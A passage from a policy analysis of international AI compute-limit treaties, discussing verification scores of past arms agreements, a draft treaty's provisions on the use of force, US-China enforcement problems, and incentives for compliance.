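Each agreement received a score from 0 to 100, based on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each had a weight of 2. Whether inspections happen automatically, and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, each had a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means, such as satellites, had lower weights.

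High-risk treaties scored 13.97 points higher on average than low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The table gives the study's scores for individual agreements and adds what has happened to each since.

| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear weapons) | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
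| INF Treaty (US and Soviet missiles) | 53.74 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 | 48.82 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 | United States and Russia have left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

Wan and colleagues conclude that whether an arms agreement includes intrusive inspections depends more on politics than on how dangerous the weapons are. Washington and Moscow accepted such inspections because each had the same reason to demand them and the same ability to insist. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and triggers more readily than deep access to systems and training data.

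The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and set its own weights, so small differences between scores mean little. The scores also reflect what each treaty provides, whether or not anyone uses it. Still, the broad pattern is believable, and it favours starting with inspections between the United States and China. The last column raises doubts about how long such an arrangement might last, since the three agreements with the weakest checks survive partly by requiring so little of their members.

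### The use of force

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

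The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other parties, including the target, promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

The two-member Council can find a violation only if both members agree, so China and the United States could each block a finding against itself. In a dispute between them, the draft offers no way to reach a joint decision after a query goes unanswered, and each country then chooses its own response. No state needs the Council's permission before it attacks. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but the Council might never issue one.

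Supporters of the treaty's self-defence article argue that states would act in self-defence whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They expect clear rules to deter violators better and make abuse less likely. The self-defence argument has a legal weakness, because the UN Charter speaks of self-defence when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The Charter overrides other treaties when they conflict. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

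Force may also destroy the evidence that inspectors need. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA has been unable to check on 440.9 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. New American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 started a war that was still going on in September.

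Chips are easier to replace than a uranium enrichment plant, and a copy of a trained model on a portable drive can survive the destruction of its data centre. An attack on the data centre would therefore have to come before the training run finished, when evidence of a violation is weakest.

False accusations become more likely when a regulator or a state does not enforce the limit. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, citing a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. Outside experts later cast serious doubt on the evidence. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, shortly after the UN had withdrawn inspectors who had not finished looking for them. A lower compute threshold would make such mistakes more likely, because a cluster forbidden under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about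 as much cooling as a hospital or a hotel and can look like one from the air.

The drafters could reduce this danger by allowing force only after the technical body had published its measurements and the accused state had refused an inspection. Other governments can see a refusal for themselves. The invasion of Iraq shows that a determined attacker may go ahead even when the accused state has let inspectors in, but under this rule the treaty would not permit the attack.

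The threat of force against a nuclear power is hardly credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines why American progress in AI might provoke a preventive attack by a rival. It warns that a government might risk nuclear war if it believed its survival was at stake, although researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Article XII could make a government more afraid for its survival, since a government under suspicion would expect an attack and might strike first.

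### Why the United States and China are the hardest cases

The argument against relying on enforcement runs as follows:

1. A limit on training is worth little unless it binds the United States and China, which lead AI development and could break the limit most easily.
2. Either country can veto a Security Council resolution, ignore a tribunal and make sanctions expensive for those who impose them. An attack on either risks nuclear war.
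3. Nobody can therefore force either country to keep to the limit.
4. Each will comply only while it prefers mutual restraint to a race. Its main answer to cheating is to stop restraining itself.
5. The more valuable advanced AI appears, the stronger the temptation to cheat becomes, so the agreement is weakest when it matters most.

Most of this is right, but the steel and rare earth cases show only that pressure can work on great powers in matters far less important to them than military strength. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, and adds that a reputation is worth more if countries with and without advanced AI keep trading with each other.

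Patell and Guest explain why reputation may not be enough to make a government keep a public promise. The promise binds a government only if it would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. A decisive lead in AI might be worth more than any reputation, and voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a rival. Intentions also change as new leaders take office and as power changes the people who have it. Patell and Guest write about American promises not to misuse such a lead, but their reasoning applies equally to a promise not to seek one.

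A great power that catches another cheating on a treaty usually withdraws. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it left, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned. Under the general law of treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend or end it. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state must give up its large clusters even if it leaves because its rival cheated. No government would accept those terms if the rival kept its chips, so the draft should include an exception.

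Suppose a state gains A per month from cheating until its rival finds out and responds, which takes T months. The agreement then collapses, and the state loses the benefit of mutual restraint, worth V per month, for the N months that the agreement would otherwise have lasted. Cheating doesn't pay if

A × T < V × N

Suppose a secret lead is worth five times as much per month to a state as restraint, and the agreement would otherwise last 24 months. If the rival needs three months to respond, cheating is worth only 15 months of restraint, so the state should comply. If the rival needs six months, cheating is worth 30 months of restraint, and the state gains more by cheating. Lower thresholds favor cheating because smaller runs are harder to find, which delays the rival's response. The calculation also fails if the state expects to win so completely that its rival can never respond.

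Going back to racing to train larger models is an odd punishment if both governments fear that race. The tariffs the EU threatened over steel would mainly have hurt American exporters, but if China exceeded the limit and the United States responded with an even larger training run, there would be two dangerous models instead of one. A government that took the danger seriously would hesitate to retaliate this way, though it would also be less inclined to cheat. The treaty should therefore provide for milder responses first, such as extra inspections or a suspension of chip deliveries.

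#### Faster detection

Supporters of mutual verification answer that each country can make cheating unattractive by detecting it sooner. Harack and colleagues argue that verification can help deadlocked countries reach a workable compromise, and that new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 INF Treaty possible.

The ozone treaty provides an encouraging example. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chlorofluorocarbon. The following year, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell without anyone having to impose sanctions. But Beijing had little reason to protect these businesses, and it might have responded differently if they had belonged to the army.

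Detection also helps only against a state that wants to hide its violations. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for finding secret violations do not prevent open ones. If a government announced that it was going to exceed the limit, its rivals would gain only an early warning.

#### Dependence on other countries' chips

China still has difficulty making the most advanced chips in large numbers, so losing foreign supplies would hurt it. The United States also relies on Taiwan for processors, the Netherlands for manufacturing machines and China for rare earths. In 2025 Washington and Beijing each tightened controls on exports that the other needed and couldn't easily replace, then suspended some of those controls in a truce that autumn.

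The threat to withhold chips gives a treaty some force, but less each year. A country that fears an embargo will stockpile chips and build its own factories, and the Huawei case suggests that it will make progress. Once it no longer needs foreign chips, the threat has no force. A falling threshold brings that moment closer because a violation then requires fewer chips. It also increases the number of actors who could break the agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so the supplier countries would have more actors to watch.

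Scher and colleagues mention stronger forms of dependence that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the two countries could keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either withdrew.

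Any of these could stop even a great power, at least as long as it had no large stock of other chips. They would also let a rival damage that power's economy during an unrelated crisis, for example over Taiwan. Chips that stop temporarily when approval lapses seem safer than a switch that destroys them, because governments could reverse a mistake.

#### Benefits that a violator would lose

A treaty can also encourage compliance by giving members benefits that they would lose if they broke the limit. These could include chips for permitted uses, access to safe models, a role in joint research such as GUARD, and a share of the income if someone eventually builds a safe and highly profitable system.

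A promise to share future profits from advanced AI systems could be a strong incentive for most countries, since they couldn't build such systems themselves. It is a weaker incentive for the United States and China, which could. Patell and Guest also point out that whoever controls the system when the profits are due may be powerful enough to keep everything.

The 2015 agreement with Iran shows that the side offering the benefits can be the first to abandon a deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. An AI treaty would do better to deliver its benefits in small, regular instalments, such as monthly allowances of computing time for permitted work. Each side would then have something to lose every month, and neither would have to trust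 the other to keep a promise years later.
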